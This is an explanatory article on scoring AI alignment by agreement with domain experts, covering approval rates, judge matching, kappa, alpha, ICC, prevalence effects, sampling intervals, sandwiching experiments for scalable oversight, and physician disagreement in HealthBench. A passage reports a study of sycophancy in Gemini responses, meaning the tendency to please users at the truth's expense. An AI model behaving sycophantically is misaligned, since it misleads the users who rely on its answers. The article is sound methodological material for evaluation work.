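# Measuring AI alignment by agreement with domain experts on held-out queries

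## What does it mean to score alignment against domain experts?

In AI research, alignment is the degree to which a system does what people want, as opposed to what it is able to do. It can't be measured directly, so developers of systems for medicine, law or science often turn to domain experts, people with recognised training and practice in the field. The developers put questions to the system, ask the experts to judge the results, and report how often the system and the experts agree. One name for such a score is alignment accuracy, the share of held-out queries on which a system's output or verdict matches the experts' reference judgment. The term seems to have no standard definition, and scores with this or a similar name can measure at least three different things.

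### From a pile of questions to a percentage

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The company wants to know to what extent pharmacists would endorse those answers.

The company collects questions and sets 200 of them aside as held-out queries. Nobody uses these to train, prompt or tune the chatbot, because a system that has already been given a question may repeat a memorized answer. The mix of questions also matters. For a clinical pharmacy test, *Comparative Analysis of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems in Solving Clinical Pharmacy Problems* included 20 medication questions, two on each of ten topics such as dosage, interactions and storage. A test with thirty questions on storage and none on interactions would probably be easier.

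The chatbot then answers each question. One answer per question is enough for this example, but some studies collect several. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models recognise how urgently a patient needs care, ran every model five times on each case and kept the most common answer.

Three pharmacists, working separately, label each response "acceptable" or "not acceptable". For their labels to be comparable, they need a rubric, a set of written criteria. Rubrics can be strict. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, two supervising pharmacists checked model responses against 270 medication problems from an official answer key. A response earned the point only if it named the problem and gave a reason consistent with the key. In HealthBench, a large dataset for evaluating medical AI, physicians mark single criteria as met or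 not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that they still disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Each response now has three labels, but scoring requires a single reference label. With three pharmacists and two options there is always a majority, so the company uses the majority label. Other projects choose the reference label differently. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, used at least two annotators per item and brought in a third when they disagreed. Linzmayer and colleagues had five emergency physicians rate each case on an ordered scale and took a form of median. They then excluded 217 of the 667 cases from the accuracy test because the physicians disagreed too much, so the accuracy they report covers only the clearer cases.

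What remains is counting:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, $x_i$ is one item, $f(x_i)$ is the system's output for it, and $y_i$ is the reference label. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the output and label are identical and 0 otherwise, so a system that matches the label on 160 of 200 items scores 0.80.

One can also compare the system with each expert in turn, without merging their labels. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) do this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, leaving out one annotator at a time. This can change the score. If two pharmacists accept a response and one rejects it, a system that accepts it gets a full point against the majority label, but only two thirds of a point as an average over the three pharmacists.

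### Three scores under one name

The formula leaves open what $f$ is, and this is where the different meanings come in.

The *approval rate* is the share of responses that the experts accept. If the majority of pharmacists accept 170 of the 200 responses, the approval rate is 85%. The formula does not strictly apply here, because the chatbot gives no verdict to compare with theirs, so one counts how often $y_i$ is "acceptable". In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, clinicians approved of 79% of a model's answers for clarity and 65% for completeness. The statistic for agreement among the raters was close to zero or negative on every quality they rated, so these percentages give little reason to think that they liked the same answers.

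The *answer match* is the share of questions on which the chatbot gives the same answer as the experts, who answer the questions themselves. This only works with answers short enough to compare. For example, pharmacists asked whether a patient can take ibuprofen with a blood thinner might choose between "yes", "no" and "ask your doctor first". Say the chatbot gives their agreed answer on 130 of the 200 questions, or 65%. This is consistent with the 85%, because a pharmacist who would have said "yes" can still accept a cautious "ask your doctor first". Pharmacists can also reject a response whose answer matches theirs, such as a correct "no" followed by a reason none of them would accept.

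The *judge match* concerns a different system altogether. Pharmacists' time is expensive, so the company may bring in an automated judge, a language model that reads the question, the response and the rubric and produces a label. Now $f$ is the judge, and each item is a question together with the chatbot's response. If the judge accepts 136 of the 170 responses that the pharmacists accepted, and rejects 24 of the 30 that they rejected, it matches them on 160 items, or 80%. That number grades the judge. The chatbot could be dreadful and the judge match could still be 80%. (A judge that accepted everything would score 85% here while missing every bad response, which is one motive for chance-corrected measures such as kappa.)

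Published papers use terms such as "alignment" and "accuracy" loosely. *AMA-Bench* uses "reliable alignment with human judgment" to describe a judge match (its judge was right on 92.67% of 300 human-labelled items). *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) uses the heading of human alignment for both a judge match (0.93 on F1, another measure of matching labels) and something much closer to an approval rate (89% of translations passed a human-acceptability criterion). In *ProSearch* (2026), a benchmark for finding laboratory protocols, "accuracy" means how often experts agreed with relevance labels that a model had produced. In *T-FIX* (2025), "expert alignment" means how well the claims in a model's explanation fit the categories experts reason with. Calderon and colleagues add that many studies with model-made labels never explicitly check them against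 human judgment.

The three scores can differ widely for one product, so a vendor and a critic could each accurately quote a different one. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a language-model tool for emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Two critical care clinicians rated its output on 40 written cases and gave it an average of 5.75 out of 6. On a separate set of 10,030 cases, the tool picked the reference urgency level, one of five, 57.5% of the time. GPT-5.2 also rated the tool's output on the 40 cases as an automated judge, and the correlation between its scores and the clinicians' averaged 0.19, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none.

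The comparison is imperfect because the cases differ and the average rating includes qualities like clarity and brevity, on which a tool can do well while getting the urgency wrong. But the clinicians also gave 5.35 for the appropriateness of the triage recommendation itself. Part of the gap probably comes from requiring an exact match. Agreement rose from 57.5% to 86.1% when Heerschap and colleagues also accepted answers one level too urgent, an error a clinician may well forgive. The correlation is low partly because ratings bunched at the top of the scale leave little variation for a judge to track. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge did no better (0.186) on a rival tool whose ratings averaged 4.63.

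### Why use experts?

In many fields, few people other than experts can tell a good answer from one that is merely plausible. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 online participants two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Working alone, the participants got 55% right, while guessing would get 50%. That is too close to chance to trust such a panel to check a chatbot for dosing errors.

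An answer key, where one exists, can replace much of the experts' judgment. The two pharmacists in the prescription study had an official key and gave the same mark on 97% of the items. Patients' questions rarely come with a key. In *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions*, two experts marked ChatGPT's reply to "Will the dose need to be adjusted?", a question about the blood thinner warfarin. They gave it the same mark for accuracy, but because of the extra detail, one gave it 5 for clarity and completeness and the other gave it 4. Somebody has to decide whether that detail helps, and a pharmacist is a good choice because pharmacists know what happens to patients who misunderstand it.

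The choice of annotator changes the result. Heerschap and colleagues had clinicians and non-clinicians rate how well the triage tools communicated, and the two groups' ratings hardly correlated (0.13 for one tool, −0.12 for the other). This doesn't show that the clinicians were right, since patients are arguably the better experts on whether a text is clear to them.

### Sandwiching

Alignment researchers have given experts a more specific job in sandwiching, an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It is used to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may be better at the task than their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Researchers pick a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts, which is where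 the name comes from. The non-experts then try to get the model to do the task reliably, using any technique that doesn't involve help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts come in only at the end, to check how well it went.

Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician could read, along with plenty of debunked research and social media chatter. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get only the good advice out of it. If they find a method and experts confirm that it works, there is some hope that it will also work on systems that no expert can check.

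Bowman and colleagues tried a reduced version. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of them specialised, with and without a chat assistant. Participants alone and the assistant alone each got 57.2% right, and the best prompting method raised the assistant's score to 65.6%. Participants who could talk to the assistant reached 75.4%, against a published estimate of 90% for experts. The ordering was the same on a reading task with a five-minute limit, where people alone scored 48.6%, the assistant at its best 66.9%, and the two together 76.8%.

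However, no expert took part in this experiment. Bowman and colleagues scored everyone against the datasets' existing answers, so the result measures agreement with a stored answer key. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, feedback that a real overseer would lack, and excluded one of the five participants on each task for doing too well unaided. They disclose all of this and present the experiment as a proof of concept.

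The follow-up by Recchia and colleagues was less encouraging. They chose questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four that each participant saw. After questioning the model, participants got 71% right, less than the 75% they would have got by accepting its direct answers. Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2022 data and found that, on the exam questions, people who talked to the assistant for more than one turn were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants answered what they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That raises the combined score of person and model without anyone learning to spot the model's mistakes, and the advantage should shrink as models become able to answer whatever the participants can.

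Later work has kept the sandwiching design but replaced most of the people with language models. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied non-experts who commission a website. In most runs, one language model played the non-expert and another replaced the expert as judge of the resulting requirements document. Their "alignment score" is the share of the user's requirements that the document meets. With GPT-5 as the writer, the score was 0.503 after free conversation and 0.670 after a structured series of small questions. How far that improvement can be trusted depends on how accurately the judge matches the document to the user's requirements, although human judges who scored some of the finished websites also preferred the structured method.

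*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a system's performance on tasks too broad for any single expert, partly from labels that identify a wrong answer instead of the right one. Such methods still seem confined to research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

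### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result. A bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same weight when you step off and back on. For the medication chatbot, reliability depends on whether the same pharmacist would give the same label next week, whether a different pharmacist would give that label too, and whether the chatbot would repeat its response. Software can easily be consistent without being accurate. The rival triage tool that Heerschap and colleagues tested, which added fixed rules to the language model, gave each of the 40 cases the same urgency level in all 20 runs. But on the large set it matched the reference level only 42.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the less consistent tool. Automated judges can have the same problem. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose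 scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what its users say it measures. A scale may give your weight accurately to the gram, but reading that weight as a measure of your fitness would be a mistake. The property a score is meant to capture is called its construct. Here the construct is some stated form of alignment, and whether agreement with experts amounts to alignment has to be tested.

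Even the response format can affect the score. Linzmayer and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 chose the reference urgency level in 85.3% of clear cases when it had to pick one of four options. When it replied in ordinary conversation and GPT-4.1 classified the urgency the reply conveyed, agreement fell to 71.9%, and the share of replies that understated the urgency rose from 7.1% to 25.6%. Not every model did worse in conversation; Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 70.8% to 78.0%. Some of Claude's drop may come from errors in GPT-4.1's classifications, since it agreed with human labellers on between 74.8% and 83.8% of a sample of 132 replies, though the two humans agreed with each other on only 73.3%. Still, patients see the conversational replies, so the 71.9% figure is more useful to a developer worried about patients who stay home when they shouldn't.

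## How is agreement calculated, and why do the formulas differ?

Suppose two pharmacists label the same 200 chatbot responses "acceptable" or "not acceptable". The simplest measure of their agreement is percent agreement, $p_o$, the share of responses they label the same way. The calculation is the same as for alignment accuracy, with a second annotator in place of the system.

Percent agreement is a sensible first look at any set of labels and is easy to understand, but it also counts agreement that happens by chance. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text from the University of York, gives an example in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects, which is exactly the rate expected if their ratings were independent.

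Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the lucky part:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Here $p_{1k}$ is the share of items to which the first annotator gives label $k$, and $p_{2k}$ is the same share for the second. Their product is how often both would choose $k$ if each labelled at random at those rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Kappa suits two annotators and a fixed set of labels. In *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, Carletta (1996) urged computational linguists to adopt it from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, because their own reliability figures were hard to compare.

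### More annotators and longer scales

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to panels. If $m$ annotators label each item and $n_{ik}$ of them give item $i$ the label $k$, then

$$P_i = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1), \qquad \kappa_F = \frac{\bar P - \sum_k p_k^2}{1 - \sum_k p_k^2}$$

$P_i$ is the share of annotator pairs that agree on item $i$ (a 2–1 split among three pharmacists gives 1/3), $\bar P$ is its average over the items, and $p_k$ is the share of all labels that are $k$. The formula works when every item has the same number of labels, even if different people labelled different items.

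Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels, while Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies. The results differ when one annotator is stricter than another. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, reanalyzed the diagnoses of two neurologists who classified the same 149 Winnipeg patients on a four-step scale from "certain" to "doubtful" multiple sclerosis. The neurologist from Winnipeg called 84 cases certain, the one from New Orleans called only 44 certain, and they agreed on 64 of the 149 cases, or 43%. Cohen's formula gives 0.21 for these data and the pooled formula gives 0.18. The pooled formula seems the better choice for reference labels, where a difference in strictness is part of the problem.

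Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreements instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average difference between labels that different annotators gave to the same item. $D_e$ is the average difference between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. The user chooses how to measure difference. For plain categories it is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't, and for numbers on an evenly spaced scale it is the squared distance between them. Alpha is useful when labels are missing or some disagreements are worse than others. With two annotators, two possible labels and no missing labels, it is nearly the same as kappa.

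How the difference between labels is measured can change the result considerably. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example with four observers and 12 items, where seven of the 48 possible labels are missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the labels 1 to 5 are treated as names, 0.815 if they are ranks and 0.849 if they are evenly spaced numbers, because most of the disagreements were between neighbouring values. Ranks make sense for the urgency of a patient's case, because "see a doctor today" is closer to "go to hospital now" than "stay at home" is. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio think weighted coefficients like this suit many labelling tasks better, but warn that their values are even harder to interpret.

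When annotators give ratings on a numerical scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. In its simplest form,

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{single}} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{averaged}} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/k}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between items, $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between annotators rating the same item, and $k$ is the number of annotators. The single-rater version tells you how far to trust one clinician's rating, and the averaged version how far to trust the mean of $k$ clinicians. If the two variances are equal, the single-rater value is 0.50, but the average of three raters gets 0.75. A paper that reports an intraclass correlation of 0.75 without saying which one it used has left out something important.

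### The prevalence problem

Suppose the two pharmacists both accept 170 of the 200 responses and both reject 10. They split on the other 20, with each pharmacist the stricter one on 10 of them. They agree on 180 items, or 90%. Each has accepted 180 responses in all, so by luck they would agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ of them, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

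On a balanced set, they both accept 90 responses, both reject 90, and again disagree on 20, with each accepting 10 that the other rejects. Agreement is still 90%, but the agreement expected by chance is now only 50%, so kappa is $(0.90 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.80$.

The lower figure is arguably worth taking seriously. When one pharmacist rejects a response, the other also rejects it only 10 times out of 20 in the lopsided set, compared with 90 times out of 100 in the balanced set. The pharmacists in the lopsided set agree that most responses are fine but often disagree about which ones are bad, and the company may have hired them to find the bad ones.

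Kappa can fall even when raters are just as accurate as before. Suppose two pharmacists each mislabel a random 5% of responses. Their kappa will be about 0.81 if half of the responses are bad, but about 0.61 if only a tenth are. So it's risky to compare kappas from datasets with different shares of bad responses.

Kappa is not very informative when nearly all items get the same grade. In *SciToT* (Fris, Tao and colleagues, 2026), two annotators graded 100 machine-written search queries from 0 to 2. They gave the top grade 92.5% of the time for relevance and 94.5% of the time for clarity. Kappa, weighted for the size of each disagreement, was only 0.210 for relevance and −0.034 for clarity, although the published figures imply that the annotators agreed on 89 of the 100 queries in both cases. With so few low grades, kappa depends on whether the two annotators happened to mark down the same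 queries.

Statisticians have proposed alternatives that are less sensitive to prevalence. With two labels, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, is simply

$$\text{PABAK} = 2p_o - 1$$

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but sets $p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of "acceptable" labels. Researchers report PABAK and AC1 alongside kappa when nearly all labels are the same. PABAK is 0.80 for both sets of 200, while AC1 is 0.88 for the lopsided set and 0.80 for the balanced one.

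But on the lopsided set, the automated judge that accepts everything matches either pharmacist on 180 of 200 responses, the same 90% as the other pharmacist. The agreement expected by chance is also 90%, since $1 \times 0.9 + 0 \times 0.1 = 0.9$, so the judge's kappa is 0. Its PABAK is 0.80, the same as for the two pharmacists, and its AC1 is 0.89, slightly higher than theirs. Neither PABAK nor AC1 can therefore be the main evidence that a judge works.

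The choice of coefficient can change how strong agreement appears on the same labels, as a recent alignment benchmark shows. In *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, Kim and Kim (2026) test whether a model keeps to the perspective a user asked for, such as a purely economic account of the fall of Rome. Three annotators with graduate training checked 180 items. One of their tasks was to decide whether the competing explanations (military ones, for example) were true but clearly distinct from the requested one. On this task, pairs of annotators agreed 81.9% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.421 and PABAK was 0.638, which Kim and Kim call "substantial". They attribute the lower kappa to the high share of positive labels, 80.6%.

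Kim and Kim's arithmetic is right. With labels that lopsided, chance alone gives 68.7% agreement, which makes kappa 0.42. An even split would have made it 0.638. But PABAK is only the 81.9% raw agreement on a different scale, so it isn't a second piece of evidence. Elsewhere in the same paper, humans and an automated judge agreed on 82.7% of 220 yes-or-no decisions, with a kappa of 0.64. The percentages are almost equal but the kappas are far apart, much as in the two sets of 200. Kim and Kim do report the raw agreement, the kappa and the share of positive labels, so readers can check all this.

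### Misses and false alarms

Kappa and alpha treat both parties alike. This is reasonable for two pharmacists, neither of whom is the official standard, but less suitable when a company scores a judge against reference labels. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, reserves the word "accuracy" for correspondence with a trusted standard, and adds that such standards are rarely available. When there is one, the judge can make two different mistakes, passing a response the pharmacists rejected (a miss) or rejecting one they accepted (a false alarm).

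Two rates keep these apart. If a "positive" is a response that the pharmacists rejected,

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{bad responses caught}}{\text{all bad responses}}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{\text{good responses passed}}{\text{all good responses}}$$

Take the lopsided set with one pharmacist's labels as the reference: 180 good responses and 20 bad ones. These three judges all match the pharmacist on 90% of items:

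| Judge | Misses (of 20) | False alarms (of 180) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.47 |
| Catches half | 10 | 10 | 50% | 94% | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Cautious | 2 | 18 | 90% | 90% | 0.59 | 0.79 |

If a false alarm takes up five minutes of a pharmacist's time and a miss may put a patient in hospital, these judges are not equally good. Suppose we count each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 10. The cautious judge's errors then total 38, compared with 110 for the judge that catches half and 200 for the judge that accepts everything. Percent agreement is the right summary only if both mistakes are equally bad.

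Macro F1, in the last column, is common in machine learning. For each label $k$ one computes

$$F1_k = \frac{2\,TP_k}{2\,TP_k + FP_k + FN_k}$$

where $TP_k$ counts the items that correctly received label $k$, $FP_k$ those that received it wrongly, and $FN_k$ those that should have received it but didn't. Macro F1 is the plain average over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. It is handy when there are several labels and the rare ones matter.

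Kappa and macro F1 both rank these three judges sensibly, but neither accounts for how harmful a miss is. A judge that caught all 20 bad responses but raised 30 false alarms would have a kappa of 0.50. One that missed eight and raised four false alarms would have a kappa of 0.63, but I doubt many hospitals would prefer the second judge for drug advice.

 

High sensitivity has its own price. Half of the cautious judge's 36 rejections are false alarms, because good responses are so much more common than bad ones. A company would need to know that before sending every rejected response to a pharmacist. (The same two rates also go into methods that correct a chatbot's score for the judge's errors.)

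### Where the thresholds come from

Papers often describe a coefficient with a word, usually one from Landis and Koch's scale. They called values below 0 poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They gave no evidence for these boundaries, which they called "clearly arbitrary", and offered them as benchmarks for discussing their one example, which involved neurologists.

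Psychologists often use the bands that Domenic Cicchetti published in 1994: poor below 0.40, fair from 0.40 to 0.59, good from 0.60 to 0.74, and excellent from 0.75. These are also conventions, which Cicchetti presented as rules of thumb for psychological assessment instruments, and they aren't specific to grading language model output.

Krippendorff gives more justification for his limits, which are an alpha of at least 0.80, or at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions. In his 1980 textbook on content analysis, he observed that correlations between hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is below 0.8. This practical reason applies to researchers looking for relationships between variables, but a company checking whether its chatbot gives safe advice uses the labels for a different purpose. After Carletta's paper, computational linguists also applied the rule to kappa,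 although Krippendorff set it for alpha.

These scales can contradict each other. A coefficient of 0.64 is "substantial" for Landis and Koch and "good" for Cicchetti, but below Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions. A pass mark also doesn't show where the disagreements are. Artstein recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data, such as difficult items or unusual annotators, and not only to accept or reject a labelling scheme.

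### Sampling error

Any of these numbers would come out differently with another batch of questions. For a simple percentage, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of items, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a system matches the experts on 85 of 100 items, the interval runs from about 77% to 91%. With 850 of 1,000, it narrows to between 83% and 87%. The formula also works well when the observed share is at or near 0% or 100%. For 100 matches out of 100, it gives 96% to 100%, whereas the familiar "plus or minus" formula gives an interval of zero width.

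The interval assumes that the items are independent draws from the queries of interest. Reusing prompts breaks that assumption. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) studied sycophancy (the tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth) in 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models to only 350 prompts. Keough estimates that these responses carry as much information as about 1,716 independent ones, so the paper's intervals are roughly 2.3 times too narrow.

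Sampling error is an even bigger problem when the label of interest is rare. To validate the automated judge in this audit, Keough compared its verdicts with a human consensus on 73 responses. They matched on 95.89%, with a kappa of 0.78. But the humans had found only nine sycophantic responses, and the judge missed three of them, giving it a sensitivity of 66.67%. Its specificity was 100%. A judge that never flagged anything would have matched the humans on 64 of the 73 responses, or 88%.

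With only nine positives, each one has a large effect on kappa. One more miss would have lowered it to 0.69, and one fewer would have raised it to 0.86. Keough's 95% interval for kappa runs from 0.42 to 1.00, or from "moderate" to "almost perfect" agreement. The interval comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 73 responses from the original 73, with repeats allowed, and recalculates kappa each time. Nearly 5% of these draws contain none of the three misses and give a kappa of 1.00, which is why the interval extends that high. The Wilson interval for sensitivity is about 35% to 88%.

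A rule of thumb in ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of a software manual, could have been used to spot the problem beforehand. Under this rule, a sample should be large enough to produce at least five agreements by chance on each label. Keough's sample would produce fewer than one on the sycophantic label. The lopsided set of 200 would produce only two on "not acceptable", and the company would need 500 responses to reach five.

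Keough's ratings had limitations beyond the number of responses. The five raters were Keough, three members of his family and one other person, and none of them served as a domain expert. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.58 on the yes-or-no verdict and 0.21 on the underlying five-point scale. Part of that drop may come from the formula, since ordinary kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as complete disagreement. The 0.58 leaves out one pair because one rater gave the same label to all 18 responses that both had rated. Counting that pair as zero lowers the average to 0.52. Keough discloses all of this, withdraws a higher figure from an earlier version, and describes the human ratings as a consistency check, not as independent ground truth.

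## How much do experts disagree about AI answers, and why?

Experts often disagree when they judge the same AI answer. How often they disagree depends on the field, what they have to decide, how good the answers are and how researchers measure disagreement.

The table below covers seven recent evaluations, four of them about health. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the physicians' labels in HealthBench. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports on clinicians' reviews of replies to people in distress. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had psychiatrists rate mental health advice. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) covers emotional support. Outside health, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had professionals compare AI work with human work in 44 occupations for *GDPval* (2025). In *Can LLMs Reason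 in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues tested a model on human rights cases. *RAVEL* (2026) covers writing.

| Study | Field | Experts | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Medicine | 186 physicians, usually 2 per case | Criterion met or not met | 78% of pairs (HealthBench's makers report 55–75%) |
| OpenAI | Mental health | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Response desirable or undesirable | 71–77% |
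| Patwardhan and colleagues | 44 occupations | 3 professionals per sample | Prefer the model's work, the human's, or neither | 70.8%, with half credit for near misses |
| Raina and colleagues | Human rights law | 3 senior law students | Reasoning step present or absent | 97%; kappa 0.14 |
| Raina and colleagues | Human rights law | The same 3 students | Comprehensiveness, up to 5 points | 87% within one point; alpha 0.09 |
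| Jafari and colleagues | Psychiatry | 3 psychiatrists | Eight qualities, 1 to 5 | Intraclass correlation 0.09–0.30 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | Emotional support | 2 experts | Scores for three qualities | Kappa 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 |
| *RAVEL* | Writing | 36 writing experts, 2 per text | Quality scores | Kappa 0.71 |

The last column mixes several statistics, so it doesn't rank the fields by level of agreement. The legal study shows that a quick comparison can mislead. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, read GPT-5.4's reasoning about free speech cases at the European Court of Human Rights. They marked whether each of four standard steps was present, such as asking whether the state's interference was lawful, and then scored how comprehensively the model had handled it. They agreed 97% of the time about presence, but alpha for comprehensiveness was only 0.09.

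The 97% agreement on presence is a raw percentage, while the 0.09 for comprehensiveness is corrected for chance, so comparing them doesn't show that the students agreed about facts and disagreed about quality. The corrected figure for presence is 0.14, which is hardly better than 0.09. Raw agreement on comprehensiveness is also high, with 87% of ratings within a point of each other.

Raina and colleagues attribute the low coefficients to ratings that bunch at the top of the scale, and the bunching is extreme. Their published figures imply that the three students marked a step as absent in only 13 of 720 labels, spread across 11 steps, and that they never all marked the same step absent. The students agreed that GPT-5.4 nearly always includes the steps, but these cases offer almost no evidence on whether they would agree about a missing one.

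Patwardhan and colleagues count agreement in another way. Professionals from the relevant occupation compared a model's work, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, with a human expert's version, without labels to show which was which. One comparison took over an hour on average. A preference for the model counts as 1, a preference for the human as 0, and a tie as 0.5. Agreement between two graders is then

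$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

so a tie against a win earns half credit. The average was 70.8%. Depending on how common ties were, the graders may have given exactly the same verdict anywhere between 42% and 71% of the time. Two graders who never used ties and flipped coins would score 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and alpha less applicable because the verdicts are ordered, although alpha has a version for ordered labels.

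The clinicians in OpenAI's review judged more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations and agreed on 71% to 77% of verdicts, which OpenAI calls fair. Some of this agreement could be chance, and how much depends on the share of desirable responses, which OpenAI's post doesn't give. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.42 to 0.54 if half of the responses were desirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if 80% were.

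### Three kinds of noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein study unwanted variation in professional judgments, such as two judges giving different sentences for the same crime. They divide this variation into types that also apply to experts' grades of AI answers.

*Level noise* is a consistent difference in strictness between experts. For example, one pharmacist might accept 90% of a chatbot's responses while a colleague accepts 70% of the same ones.

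*Pattern noise* is a difference in how experts react to particular cases. One pharmacist may be strict about drug interactions and relaxed about storage, while another is the reverse. The two may accept the same share of responses but still disagree about many of them.

*Occasion noise* is variation within one person. A pharmacist rejects a response on Friday afternoon that she would have accepted on Monday morning.

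One can write a rating as a sum of these parts:

$$x_{ijt} = \mu + c_i + l_j + p_{ij} + o_{ijt}$$

Here $x_{ijt}$ is the rating that expert $j$ gives to item $i$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $c_i$ is how good experts in general consider the item, $l_j$ is this expert's leniency, $p_{ij}$ is this expert's particular reaction to this item, and $o_{ijt}$ is whatever was different that day. If the parts are independent, their variances add up:

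$$\sigma_x^2 = \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_l^2 + \sigma_p^2 + \sigma_o^2$$

Only $\sigma_c^2$ reflects something the experts agree on. To estimate level noise, researchers need each expert to rate many items. Separating pattern noise from occasion noise is harder, because the same expert has to rate the same item at least twice, preferably after forgetting the first rating.

Pathology provides some evidence of how large occasion noise can be. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies at two different times. For atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time (95% interval, 47% to 59%). Another study they cite found that pathologists' concordance on atypia was 48%. The two studies may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the apparent disagreement between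 pathologists comes from each pathologist's own inconsistency.

Borderline biopsies are close to a worst case for occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments of the same case, and they aren't AI answers. Borgohain and Mariathas still suggest that occasion noise could account for 20% to 40% of the variation they couldn't explain in HealthBench. They acknowledge that they can't check this, because no physician in the dataset graded the same case twice. Neither did any psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to grade long answers to clinical questions, did include repeat annotations and measured how often annotators agreed with themselves.

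### Physicians and HealthBench

In the HealthBench data, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases. Each case consists of a conversation, a model's response and one of 34 criteria, and 94% of the cases have exactly two graders.

The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Weighted for the number of graders, the rate of agreement between any two physicians was 78%. Borgohain and Mariathas report that HealthBench's makers gave a lower range, 55% to 75%. The difference is probably due to the statistic used. Macro F1 between physicians runs from 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes, which is almost the same range, whereas physicians split on 19% to 30% of the cases in each of its seven clusters.

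To find out why labels vary, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model with one term for the physician and one for the criterion. Physician identity explained 2.4% of the variance in labels and the criterion explained 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained.

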